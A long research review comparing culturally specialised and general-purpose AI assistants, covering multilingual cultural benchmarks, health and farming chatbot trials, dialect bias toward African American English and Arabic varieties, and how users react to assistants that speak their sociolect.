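Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, are less optimistic about the benefits of changing language. They used questions from indigenous Igbo sources that native speakers had verified. Most models already had serious gaps in cultural knowledge when answering in English, and asking in Igbo did not make those gaps significantly worse. It mainly lowered the quality of the language and made the replies less appropriate in context. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher on knowledge in Igbo. Better language skills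 can help a model use what it knows, but the models apparently knew too little to answer many of the questions about Igbo culture.

### Models from the region, frontier models and adapted models

Zhang and colleagues found a larger advantage when a model came from the region whose language they were testing. For Chinese questions, the difference was 1.44 for models made in China and 0.74 for the others. For Arabic, it was 1.25 for models from the United Arab Emirates and 0.65 for the others. For French, it was 1.05 for models from France and 0.75 for the others. Models built for Europe as a whole did not show this larger advantage. The groups are small, with only two models from the Emirates and three from France.

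A model could also show a large difference because it did badly on the English versions of the cultural questions, without knowing more than its rivals. The results therefore suggest that regional developers make local knowledge easier to access in the local language, but accuracy is more useful to a builder who wants to know which model answers more questions correctly.

The study's four frontier models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered cultural questions better in the local language than in English for most languages. They knew languages other than English well enough that limited proficiency no longer hid the advantage of using the local language.

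Five smaller models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English. On average, their gap on those questions favoured the local language by 0.52 units more than the gap for general-purpose models. Most of this difference seems to come from language skill, because the gap on neutral questions also narrowed, by 0.35. The remaining advantage grew for the two Greek models and the Polish one, and shrank slightly for the Persian and Arabic ones. These figures alone do not prove that adaptation improved the models' Greek or Arabic, because a gap can also narrow when a model's English gets worse.

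### Choosing a model and a language

A builder using a frontier model should normally ask it about local facts in the community's language. In INCLUDE-2.0, all four frontier models scored higher on region-specific questions in the local language than in English, by 4.3 to 9.7 points. Most smaller models with downloadable weights scored higher in English, by as much as 11 points. A builder using one of these could have software translate the question into English and the answer back, or choose a model already adapted to the language. Translation adds its own errors, so the builder should test both options on real questions from users.

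Models in the Middle East study matched survey answers less closely when asked in the local language, so the best language for factual questions may not be the best for questions about opinions. An assistant that handles both kinds of question needs separate tests for each.

Overall rankings are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average in INCLUDE-2.0, but another model beat it in 36 of the 91 languages. The other model's lead was statistically significant in only eight of those, so a difference of a point or two is a poor reason to switch models. Results can also differ between countries that share a language. Asking in Spanish helped more with questions about Bolivia, Costa Rica and Cuba than with those about Panama and Uruguay.

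An assistant needs another source for facts that its model lacks in every language. In Chen and colleagues' test, web search added only four or five points for GPT-5.2 and a small Doubao model, and almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3.2. The local pages were often hard to find, and models did not always use the evidence they were given. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages. Latimer's builder licensed a newspaper's archive, which helps with finding local material, but the model still has to recognise the relevant passage and use it correctly.

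## How do specialised and general assistants compare on the questions people bring to them?

Few researchers have compared a specialised assistant with a general-purpose one on the requests users actually make. The closest published comparison, of ChatBlackGPT and ChatGPT, involved no users. Several field trials involve users, but they compare a specialised assistant with alternatives such as a book club, not with a general-purpose assistant.

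Everyday requests differ from exam questions and vary between countries. Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined conversations with a free general-purpose chatbot in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*. Schooling was the most common subject in most countries. Its share tended to be larger in poorer countries, while leisure had a larger share in richer ones. People also used English more than expected where the models of the time handled the main local languages poorly. A builder who studies such logs to learn what a community wants will therefore get a picture skewed toward members who are comfortable in English.

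### ChatBlackGPT and ChatGPT

In a comparison published in April 2025, Egede and colleagues tested how both assistants handled culturally sensitive travel questions. They asked each assistant 271 questions drawn from CultureBank, a collection of cultural observations that other researchers had gathered from TikTok and Reddit. Software scored each reply for readability and for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative its wording was.

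The two assistants had similar sentiment scores and structured their replies in much the same way. But ChatBlackGPT wrote at a US school grade of about 12 to 14, which is the end of high school or the start of college, and ChatGPT at about 8 to 10. Readability formulas calculate such grades from the length of words and sentences. A common one, Flesch–Kincaid, is

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

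By this formula, a four-grade gap requires about ten extra words per sentence, or one extra syllable for every three words. "African American" has seven syllables in two words, so a reply about Black history can score as difficult even when its intended readers know every word. Longer sentences would be a more serious problem, especially for someone reading on a phone while travelling.

Egede and colleagues closely read the answers to four of the prompts to compare their content. ChatBlackGPT gave more historical background, named more specific resources and acknowledged the asker's identity more readily. These are plausible advantages for a Black traveller, but four prompts are only 1.5% of the set, and another four might have given a different impression.

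The researchers also did not check whether the answers were accurate. A reply that names an organisation looks more useful than one that suggests "local community groups", but language models sometimes invent names, and a traveller who looks for an organisation that does not exist is worse off. No Black users said which answers they preferred or tried to plan a trip with them. The study therefore shows that the assistants write differently, but it does not show that ChatBlackGPT serves its users better.

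Some online accounts treat the study as stronger evidence than it is. The research team analysed ChatBlackGPT, an existing product of Erin Reddick's, but The Prompt Index's *Unlocking Cultural Nuances* even credits the team with creating it.

The researchers planned to interview users about the two assistants. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pre-Screening Survey* recruits people for these 90-minute interviews and asks which culturally tailored tools they have used. The team does not appear to have published any results yet. The interviews could show whether people value the added history or find that it gets in the way, but they would not establish whether the assistants' facts are correct.

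### Assuming who is asking

Acknowledging a user's identity is harder when the user hasn't mentioned it. At the Aisha demonstration that The Washington Informer covered, Onyx Impact's founder, Esosa Osa, asked Aisha and ChatGPT how to talk to her son about interactions with the police. Both assistants said the conversation depends on several factors and stressed a specific protocol for how to behave. The main difference was that Aisha presumed Osa was Black.

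This conversation is familiar and frightening for many Black parents in the United States, and an answer that starts from their situation saves them from having to explain it. The assumption is also reasonable in an app advertised as putting Black identity first, because opening the app is some evidence about who the user is. Opening ChatGPT provides no such evidence, and the same assumption applied to all its users would usually be wrong.

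Aisha will sometimes make wrong assumptions about a user too. A white mother with an adopted Black son needs the same warnings about the police, but advice to draw on her own experience of being stopped would be useless to her. The harm from a wrong assumption also depends on the question. In advice about police stops, wrongly assuming that a boy is white could leave out a danger, while wrongly assuming that he is Black mostly adds caution.

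Even a correct guess about someone's race doesn't tell an assistant where their family comes from. When Osa asked what to have for dinner, Aisha suggested jerk chicken with rice and peas, a Jamaican dish. Many people would enjoy that meal, and one suggestion doesn't show a pattern. But an assistant that regularly assumed Black users were Jamaican would misjudge those whose families come from Georgia or Ethiopia. It could avoid most of these mistakes by asking, or by saying which parts of its advice apply if the son is Black.

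Users can also tell an assistant their identity, and an early version of ChatGPT responded when they did. Rasheeta Chandler and colleagues at Emory University tested the free version for *What Did You Say, ChatGPT?* (2024), a study of how Black women might use it to learn about HIV prevention. They wrote four pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed mainly in whether they mentioned race. In one pair, a college student said her doctor had brought up HIV prevention and she did not fully understand. The student was Black in one prompt and white in the other.

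*The tone of the AI tool's response was more empathetic*, an article by Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the journal where the study appeared, describes the replies. The Black student got a warm answer that acknowledged her race and that she was in college, and reassured her that her doctor cared about her well-being, while the white student got a neutral answer that mentioned neither her race nor college. In another pair, the reply about Black women added information on financial help with PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection.

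The publisher's article interprets the reassurance as an apparently deliberate effort to address Black Americans' history of medical mistrust, but one reply to one prompt is too little evidence for that, since a model's tone can change when the same prompt is run again. It is also unclear why a white student who did not understand her doctor should get less warmth. Still, the study suggests that if a user mentions her race, a general assistant could provide some of what Egede and colleagues found in ChatBlackGPT. But she has to know that her race is worth mentioning and be willing to mention it in a question about HIV.

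### Suggestions that appear while people write

Autocomplete gives people less chance to explain who they are, because its suggestions appear after the words they have typed. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested its effects on 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all of whom had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four English texts of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write with suggestions from GPT-4o or unaided.

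Suggestions cut the average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds for the Indians and from 232 to 161 seconds for the Americans. The difference between these savings was not statistically significant. The Indians took about 53% of their text from the suggestions, compared with 42% for the Americans.

According to the paper's abstract, Americans nevertheless gained more efficiency. This claim depends on a different measure, writing speed divided by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose two people each write 0.3 words per second, but one accepts two suggestions and the other accepts six. Their scores are 0.15 and 0.05, but neither score measures how much time the suggestions saved. Americans also tended to finish sooner without help, which would raise their scores on this measure.

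Agarwal and colleagues add that Indians had to edit suggestions more often, in 63.5% of texts compared with 59.4%. But each figure typically varied by more than four points when the researchers resampled their data, so chance could explain the gap. The experiment gives little reason to think Indians saved less time.

The evidence that the suggestions changed how Indians wrote is stronger. The researchers turned each text into a vector and measured the similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 when both groups wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions. With suggestions, Indians moved 0.22 standard deviations toward the Americans' unaided style, and Americans moved 0.12 toward the Indians'.

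Suggestions also made it harder for a simple program to guess a writer's country, reducing its accuracy from 90.6% to 83.5%. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. These emails requested leave and had no need to mention local food or festivals, so the suggestions had probably changed phrasing and tone as well as subject matter. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups.

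Some of the changes are easy to see in the texts. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and honouring cows. Another, who wrote with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. GPT-4o always suggested Christmas first for the festival, and pizza or sushi first for the food. Three Indians who saw suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none who wrote unaided did, but that is too few people to show that the suggestions changed anyone's preferences.

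Agarwal and colleagues did not test an autocomplete tool built for Indians. Such a tool would presumably suggest Diwali first, which might help many of them, but three of the 24 Indians who wrote unaided chose Christmas, so it would start with the wrong festival for them. The suggestions in the study also made Indian texts more like one another, and American texts too. A specialised tool could therefore reduce the American influence and still push Indians toward one standard way of describing their lives.

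### News questions in Hindi

Some communities also get less accurate answers about current events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose chatbots with web search on 14 days in February 2026. Each day, a model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six regional BBC services, based on that day's articles. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi. They averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish.

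The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi but often searched badly. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots relied on English-language sources that put the figure at 10–12%. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, including Hindi news outlets, though it accounted for only 3.1% of citations.

Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, and the chatbots did worse on questions about these in every language. Comparing questions on the same subject narrowed the gap but did not close it. The scoring also treats the BBC article as correct, but an English source that gives a different figure may cover a different period or group of workers.

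Users would probably see more mistakes than these scores suggest. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options from one day's questions in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. In another test, they added a subtle false detail to questions, as someone who half remembers a story might. Chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on well-formed questions scored 19% to 70% on these.

A Hindi assistant that searched Hindi newspapers first might avoid some of the mistakes, but no choice of sources can prevent them all. More than a quarter of the errors in the news study had causes other than failed searches, such as attaching a fact to the wrong person or ignoring what a source said. Mohamed Mann of Chromatics therefore overstated the benefit in saying that prioritising Black media outlets, as Aisha already does, guarantees that it does not misinform people. Suzgun and colleagues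 tested no specialised assistant, so it remains unclear how much a better choice of sources would help.

### Health assistants in use

Rosie is a Spanish-language chatbot for Latina mothers in the United States. It retrieves passages from health authorities and medical centres, and a small Llama model writes an answer from them. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a very small randomised trial of the chatbot, with 30 women who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and half joined a book club that gave them a children's book each month.

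Over three months, anxiety and stress fell significantly among the women with Rosie. But the two groups did not differ significantly on any mental health measure, and the trial was too small to detect anything but a very large difference. The groups also differed at the start in age, education and country of origin. Women used Rosie a lot, but they earned 50 cents for each health question they asked, up to $50, so their use is weak evidence of how often they would have asked without payment. The trial had no group using a general assistant, which could also have answered the women's questions in Spanish.

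A much larger trial in China tested lessons on using a chatbot. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents P&P Care, a chatbot designed with patients, carers and health workers that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The analysis covered 2,113 participants, who all consulted the chatbot. Half of them first took short online lessons on tasks such as starting and ending a conversation. Evaluators who did not know who had taken the lessons read the conversations and rated how aware participants were of their own health needs. The average rating was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

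The result is good evidence that the lessons helped, especially for people over 40, but it does not show whether P&P Care is better than ordinary ChatGPT, because the same lessons might have helped ChatGPT's users just as much. Li and colleagues also could not include a group receiving usual care, because there were too few doctors and some were reluctant to have their work recorded.

In Rwanda, general-purpose models gave good answers in Kinyarwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) compared models with local clinicians on 11 measures of answer quality. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and every model tested outscored the clinicians. The models scored slightly lower in Kinyarwanda than in English but still higher than the clinicians.

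*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* describes what appears to be the same set of answers. Community health workers wrote simulated requests in Kinyarwanda for help they might need, and five models and local clinicians answered 5,422 of them. The clinicians wrote in either English or Kinyarwanda, and software translated their answers into the other language, which may have lowered their scores. One of the models, Meditron-70B, specialises in medicine but could not write Kinyarwanda, so a health worker who reads only Kinyarwanda would have needed a translator to use it.

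Good answers do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. Researchers randomly assigned clinical officers to use the medical records system with or without a language model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with assistance, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The benefit to patients was uncertain and probably modest at best.

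Studies without a comparison group can still show how people use an assistant. For *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) interviewed community health workers in India and their supervisors about a WhatsApp chatbot backed by human experts, and examined its logs. They found that the chatbot gave the workers a private way to get information. A general assistant can also be private, but it would not normally pass a difficult question to a local expert.

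### Farming assistants in use

The most widely deployed of these assistants is Farmer.Chat, which gives farming advice. It has more than a million users in India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil, according to *Cultivating the Future* (2026), an article by Digital Green, the nonprofit that built it. It uses models such as GPT-4o mini, which Digital Green has fine-tuned. Digital Green also cites a 2025 study by the research company 60 Decibels, in which 70% of farmers said they had applied Farmer.Chat's advice within 30 days and 73% said they were using a digital advice service for the first time.

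60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 farmers in Kenya who used the assistant, so it may have missed people who stopped using it because they found it unhelpful. It also had no comparison group of similar farmers without the assistant, so it cannot show how many users would have made the same changes anyway, or whether their harvests improved.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) compares two ways of giving farmers readings from sensors in their own fields. The study had three 15-day phases: observation only, then a dashboard, then a WhatsApp chatbot that combined the readings with weather forecasts. Farmers largely stopped looking at the dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot nearly every day. Some of the difference could be due to changes in the weather or the crop's needs, since the chatbot always came last. The chatbot also sent alerts, which would bring people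 back. A general assistant would not have had the reading showing that a particular cotton field's moisture had dropped to 30%, so the sensors may matter more to the chatbot's usefulness than any adaptation to local culture.

Language still causes practical problems. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. To answer a spoken question, such an assistant transcribes it, translates it, produces an answer, translates the answer back and reads it aloud. Each step takes time and can introduce errors. The teams shortened the delay by hosting software in the country and limiting the amount of audio, but could not keep it consistently short.

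Trials now under way should provide better evidence on farming outcomes. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes a plan to follow about 3,000 farm households in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The villages are split equally into four groups, which get Farmer.Chat, a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, both, or neither. The team will measure farmers' knowledge, practices, production and income until March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* registers another trial of Farmer.Chat, which covers 317 villages and runs to the end of 2027.

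*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* describes a trial in northern Nigeria with a different purpose. Farmers in all four groups can use an advice tool in their local language or English, so comparing the groups will not show what the farmers would have done without the tool.

None of these trials covers schoolwork, the most common use in Daepp and Slaughter's data. The Kenyan trial also has no group using a general assistant. If farmers with Farmer.Chat grow more maize, the trial could show that giving them the app was worthwhile, but not whether they would have done as well with ChatGPT, which lacks Digital Green's adaptations.

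## Must an assistant understand its users' dialect, and should it speak it?

An assistant needs to understand the dialect its users write or speak, because if it misreads a request, its answer will be poor whatever dialect it replies in. But experiments so far give little reason for it to reply in that dialect unless a user asks. Doing so may seem friendly, or it may seem like an outsider's imitation.

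Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), a variety with its own consistent grammar. Many Black Americans and some other people speak it. AAE is a sociolect, a way of speaking tied to a social group, as is the queer slang that many LGBTQ+ Americans use.

### What a change of dialect does to accuracy

Researchers can measure understanding by asking a model the same question in two varieties of a language. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this with three sets of multiple-choice questions. Software rewrote each question in the grammar of six varieties of English, including AAE, and left the answers unchanged. In AAE, "She is always studying" became "She always be studying", where "be" marks something she does regularly.

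GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, lost a little accuracy in African American English. Its score fell from 87.7% to 85.8% on questions people had typed into Google, from 97.7% to 97.0% on science exam questions, and from 71.5% to 69.2% on a test covering 57 subjects. Its scores fell slightly more in Singaporean English, by between 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points.

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is harder to interpret because it covers only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the score could not rise. Gemma 2B, the smallest model, scored 34% on the 57-subject test in both standard English and AAE. Yet its accuracy fell by 15.6 points on the questions it had answered correctly in standard English. It must have gained about as many correct answers on other questions as it lost on these, as happens when a model often guesses.

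Performance may still drop more for AAE speakers than these tests suggest. Pan and colleagues cite research in which AAE written by people caused larger drops than AAE produced by software. The tests also provide answer options, which help a model that has only partly understood the question.

The dialect features that caused much of the drop in performance were "y'all", a missing "is" before a noun ("She a doctor"), and "it" where standard English has "there" ("It's a man outside"). In the American varieties, each alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the drop on the questions it applied to. A developer could therefore improve a model by training it on a handful of constructions.

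Dialect also affects assistants that carry out tasks. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tests agents that search a user's email and act on what they find. Dialect wording lowered their performance on all three benchmarks, even when they had found the right email, so poor searching cannot be the only cause. The model with the best scores on ordinary requests was also sensitive to the most kinds of rewording, so using a stronger model did not solve the problem. However, the test requests were a deliberate worst case, with every dialect feature used wherever it could occur, and few people would write that way.

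### When the same message gets a different label

A model can also judge a message differently because of its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) starts from 17,479 tweets in AAE. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into standard English and then back into AAE. Six models with downloadable weights then labelled the versions positive, negative or neutral.

A changed label could mean that the translation had altered the meaning. The researchers therefore calculated how often the labels matched on a narrower set of tweets:

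$$\text{consistency} = P(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{standard}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}})$$

Here *y* is the label a model gives to the original tweet, the standard version or the back-translation. The condition after the bar keeps only tweets whose original and back-translation got the same label. If translation had changed a tweet's meaning, its back-translation would often get a different label, which would exclude the tweet. The back-translation also had to sound natural to native speakers of AAE.

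Consistency ranged from 0.87 for Gemma 3 to 0.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, so between 13% and 48% of these tweets changed label with the dialect. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 also often gave different labels to two AAE versions of the same tweet, which suggests that dialect explains only part of their inconsistency. The test cannot show which label was right, but a company that used such a model to find angry complaints could miss some because of how the customer writes.

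The paper also cites earlier work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that dialect affected models' judgments of people's employability and criminality. This prejudice persisted after developers had reduced the models' open racial bias, so a model that speaks politely about Black people may still treat AAE speakers worse.

### Arabic dialects

Arabic speakers generally use regional dialects in daily life and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), most models answered more accurately when a dialogue was in Modern Standard Arabic than in dialect, but the gap was modest.

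Differences in performance between varieties within one country may be smaller still. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares a prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic with a less prestigious one. Models usually did slightly better with the prestigious variety, though the specialised Jais-2-8B did marginally better with the less prestigious one on one benchmark. The highest scores were around 66%, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal much about dialect. Many of the comparisons also changed just one grammatical feature, and models could have more difficulty with a message written entirely in dialect.

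In *DialectalArabicMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) tested 19 small Arabic and multilingual models and found that performance varied substantially between Arabic dialects. A builder therefore cannot assume that an assistant that understands one dialect will understand another.

Specialised models have a clearer advantage in writing dialect. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) tests 16 models on translating English into 16 Arabic dialects. Most could write good Modern Standard Arabic, and several kept using it even when asked for a dialect. Jais-2-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini ranked highest. Arabic-specialised and strong commercial models were the most consistent overall.

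Specialising a model in Arabic does not guarantee that it can write dialect. In *Cultural Benchmarking*, ALLaM-7B was the best of the Arabic-centred models at translating between standard and dialectal Arabic, while Hala-9B barely produced dialect. Hala's attempts at dialect averaged 0.06 on a scale of how dialectal a text is, where 0 is fully standard.

Automatic translation scores can mislead a builder. Dialects lack a standard spelling, so a good translation may share few exact words with the reference answer and score poorly on word matching. COMET, a widely used scoring model, tends to favour text close to Modern Standard Arabic and does not penalise the wrong dialect, so a builder who relied on it might choose a model that never writes the dialect users asked for.

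### Completing a sentence in the user's dialect

Models favor the standard variety in English too. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* gives the example of a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of the six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". An autocomplete tool with this preference would replace the user's way of speaking with someone else's. The preference for standard English was strongest after double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

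Some of this may be a preference for tidy text, since a language model wrote the standard versions and people wrote the tweets. The result also depends on the sample. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63% of the time in the main test but only 43% in a later test on different tweets from the same collection.

The researchers reduced the preference without retraining the models, using activation steering. As a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for matching AAE and standard texts, averaged the differences, and added the result to four layers as the model ran. After AAE text, the models then chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 points more often.

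Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one the better dialect match in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also called the steered text exaggerated less often (5% against 35%). However, all three were members of the research team. Steering also requires changing a model's activations, which a small builder who rents a model through a company's servers usually cannot do.

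### An experiment with 985 speakers

Even when a model can write a sociolect convincingly, using it may serve the sociolect's speakers worse than standard English would. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 498 Black Americans who spoke AAE and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who spoke Queer slang. Each person used two simulated assistants in random order, one writing standard English and the other the person's sociolect.

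Before using each assistant, participants watched a video, less than a minute long, of either a card trick or people passing a basketball. They were then asked about details that few viewers notice, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, the assistant offered help in a warm, moderately confident phrase, and participants chose "Use LLM's Response" or "I'll figure it out myself".

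The phrases did not include an answer, so participants could judge the assistant only by how it wrote. GPT-4 had translated the phrases from standard English, using examples of real speech and tweets for AAE and imitating celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul for Queer slang. The team kept a phrase only if at least four out of five reviewers recognised the sociolect.

Basoah and colleagues measured reliance as the share of questions on which a participant accepted the assistant's help. They measured this behaviour because people can say they trust an assistant and then ignore it, or dislike its style and still take its advice. Participants expected to earn points for accepting good suggestions and rejecting bad ones, which gave them a reason to choose carefully, but the team never calculated any points.

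The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. Positive numbers favour the standard-English assistant, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 0.12* | 0.08 |
| Trust | 0.19* | −0.03 |
| Satisfaction | 0.20* | 0.07 |
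| Lower frustration | 0.21* | 0.25* |
| Social presence | −0.05 | −0.23* |
| Preference when asked to choose | 0.44* | 0.01 |

AAE speakers favoured the standard-English assistant on every measure except social presence, the feeling of connection with the assistant. The effect on their behaviour was small and much weaker than their stated preference. Queer slang speakers felt more connected to the assistant that used their slang, but it also frustrated them more. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard-English assistant, but the difference was not statistically significant for Queer slang speakers.

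These figures come from the 399 AAE speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who thought the assistant had used their sociolect successfully, so failure to recognise the dialect cannot fully explain the AAE speakers' dislike.

People who were more satisfied with an assistant relied on it more, but satisfaction accounted for only 8% to 19% of the variation in reliance. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been a poor guide to how often people accepted help. Because the suggestions had no answers, the experiment could not show whether either assistant made people more likely to accept wrong ones.

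Participants' comments help explain the difference between the groups. Researchers tagged 32% of Queer slang speakers' comments as expressing positive emotions about the slang assistant ("I enjoy being called diva!"), compared with 4% of AAE speakers' comments about the AAE one. AAE speakers more often called the standard assistant easy to understand or suitably formal. Some thought the AAE was mocking, and one objected to an AI programmed by "someone who isn't Black" using it.

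Basoah and colleagues suggest that a machine's use of AAE may feel more intrusive than its use of Queer slang because people usually learn AAE at home as children and Queer slang later in life. This is plausible, but the AAE imitation also tried to sound like ordinary speakers, while the Queer slang imitation tried to sound like entertainers. People may enjoy exaggeration more when it imitates a drag performer than when it imitates an ordinary speaker.

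### An African American voice

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 dialogues in settings such as healthcare and shopping, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAE. Students who often used AAE then rated the chatbots. In text, the standard-English version scored best on every quality, including trustworthiness and suitability for its role, and heavy AAE scored worst. The result for AAE was more favourable in speech.

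Software then read the dialogues aloud in an African American voice. The best version combined that voice with standard-English wording and scored higher than a standard American voice on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot. Light AAE in the same voice also improved those three ratings, but heavy AAE again lowered most scores.

The heavy versions imitated pronunciation by respelling words, on average more than three times per turn. Such respelling can look like a caricature, and speech can convey an accent without it. Raters also noted that most models sounded like a young man, although the character was a middle-aged woman.

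The study is small, with 12 raters for text and eight for speech, all from one university. They read or listened to finished conversations instead of taking part in them. The software based each accent on a short recording of one speaker, so the raters may have liked that person's voice rather than the accent. The result gives only modest support to a voice like Aisha's.

A voice assistant also has to understand what its users say. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 test in which commercial speech recognition systems had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old, but a builder who adds an African American voice should check that the assistant understands its users' speech as well as it imitates it.

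### Wanting the option

Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which variety an AI tool should use in several situations. Respondents could choose standard English only, African American English only, automatic adaptation to the user, a switch between the two varieties, or no preference. Most answers favoured either standard English only or the switch. Standard English was especially popular for completing emails, while people were more open to automatic adaptation in text messages.

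In a second part of the study, 228 Black Americans rated continuations of interviews and tweets from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Models given a few examples of AAE did well on average. For the interviews, GPT-4o-mini's text scored higher than the real speaker's words (1.01 versus 0.39) on whether it sounded like something a Black American would say.

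Sandoval and colleagues treat this as evidence that models can write authentic AAE. But a model that seems more typical of a group than its actual members may be exaggerating. GPT-4o-mini's continuations also scored 1.18 for containing features of AAE, compared with 0.18 for the real speech. For tweets, raters leaned slightly toward agreeing that Llama 3's text mocked Black speech (0.14) but disagreed that the real tweets did (−0.79). Because a model can follow every rule of a dialect and still overuse its features, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) looks at how often and in which contexts models use them.

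### What users of writing tools say

Interviews with 13 Black Americans in *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) showed the same mixture of interest and unease. The researchers asked participants about their experience with writing tools, then had each person write some gossip as if texting a best friend. They watched how Google Docs corrected the text and had ChatGPT continue the story in the same style.

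Participants often complained that software did not understand them. One expected it to suggest "flake" if she typed "fleek", as in "on fleek" (perfect). They saw such corrections as a sign that the software "wasn't built for us". Many still valued it for making their writing look professional.

Participants disagreed about ChatGPT's imitation of AAE. One gave it an "A for effort", and two others thought such tools would be more inclusive if they could use AAE. Another found the continuation "almost disrespectful" and compared it to dialogue from 1970s films. But she thought an AI might sometimes reply in AAE, provided it avoided stereotypes.

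The lead researcher recruited participants largely through his own social networks and departmental channels, and most had a degree. Their views show that someone can want software to recognise a word without wanting to hear the software use it, but not how common each opinion is.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Differences in task explain much of the apparent conflict. The video experiment asked people to find facts, and Sandoval and colleagues' respondents also tended to want standard English for formal or practical tasks. They were more interested in AAE for casual conversation, which the video experiment did not test. People might therefore react differently to an assistant that helps them joke with a friend than to one that answers factual questions.

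Raters in *Finding A Voice* liked the African American voice most when the words were in standard English. This is consistent with the text experiments, in which adding dialect to the wording did not help much, so the difference between speech and text explains less than it first seems to. The result suggests that accent and wording, which a builder can change independently, have separate effects.

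Choice may explain the rest, but the evidence is indirect. In the video experiment, participants could not turn the sociolect off. The survey respondents wanted a switch, but people often value options they rarely use. None of these studies compared users who had a working switch with users who had none.

The findings on offensiveness also conflict less than they seem to, because an average rating can be favourable while a minority strongly objects. In the video experiment, only 1.4% of AAE speakers' comments called the AAE assistant disrespectful and 3.4% called it unnatural, but at those rates a product with a million users would offend many people.

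### Stereotypes in assigned identities

Giving an assistant a racial identity can change what it says as well as its language. In 2023, Meta introduced an AI profile called Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Critics called it a caricature, and Meta removed its AI profiles after they attracted wide attention in 2025.

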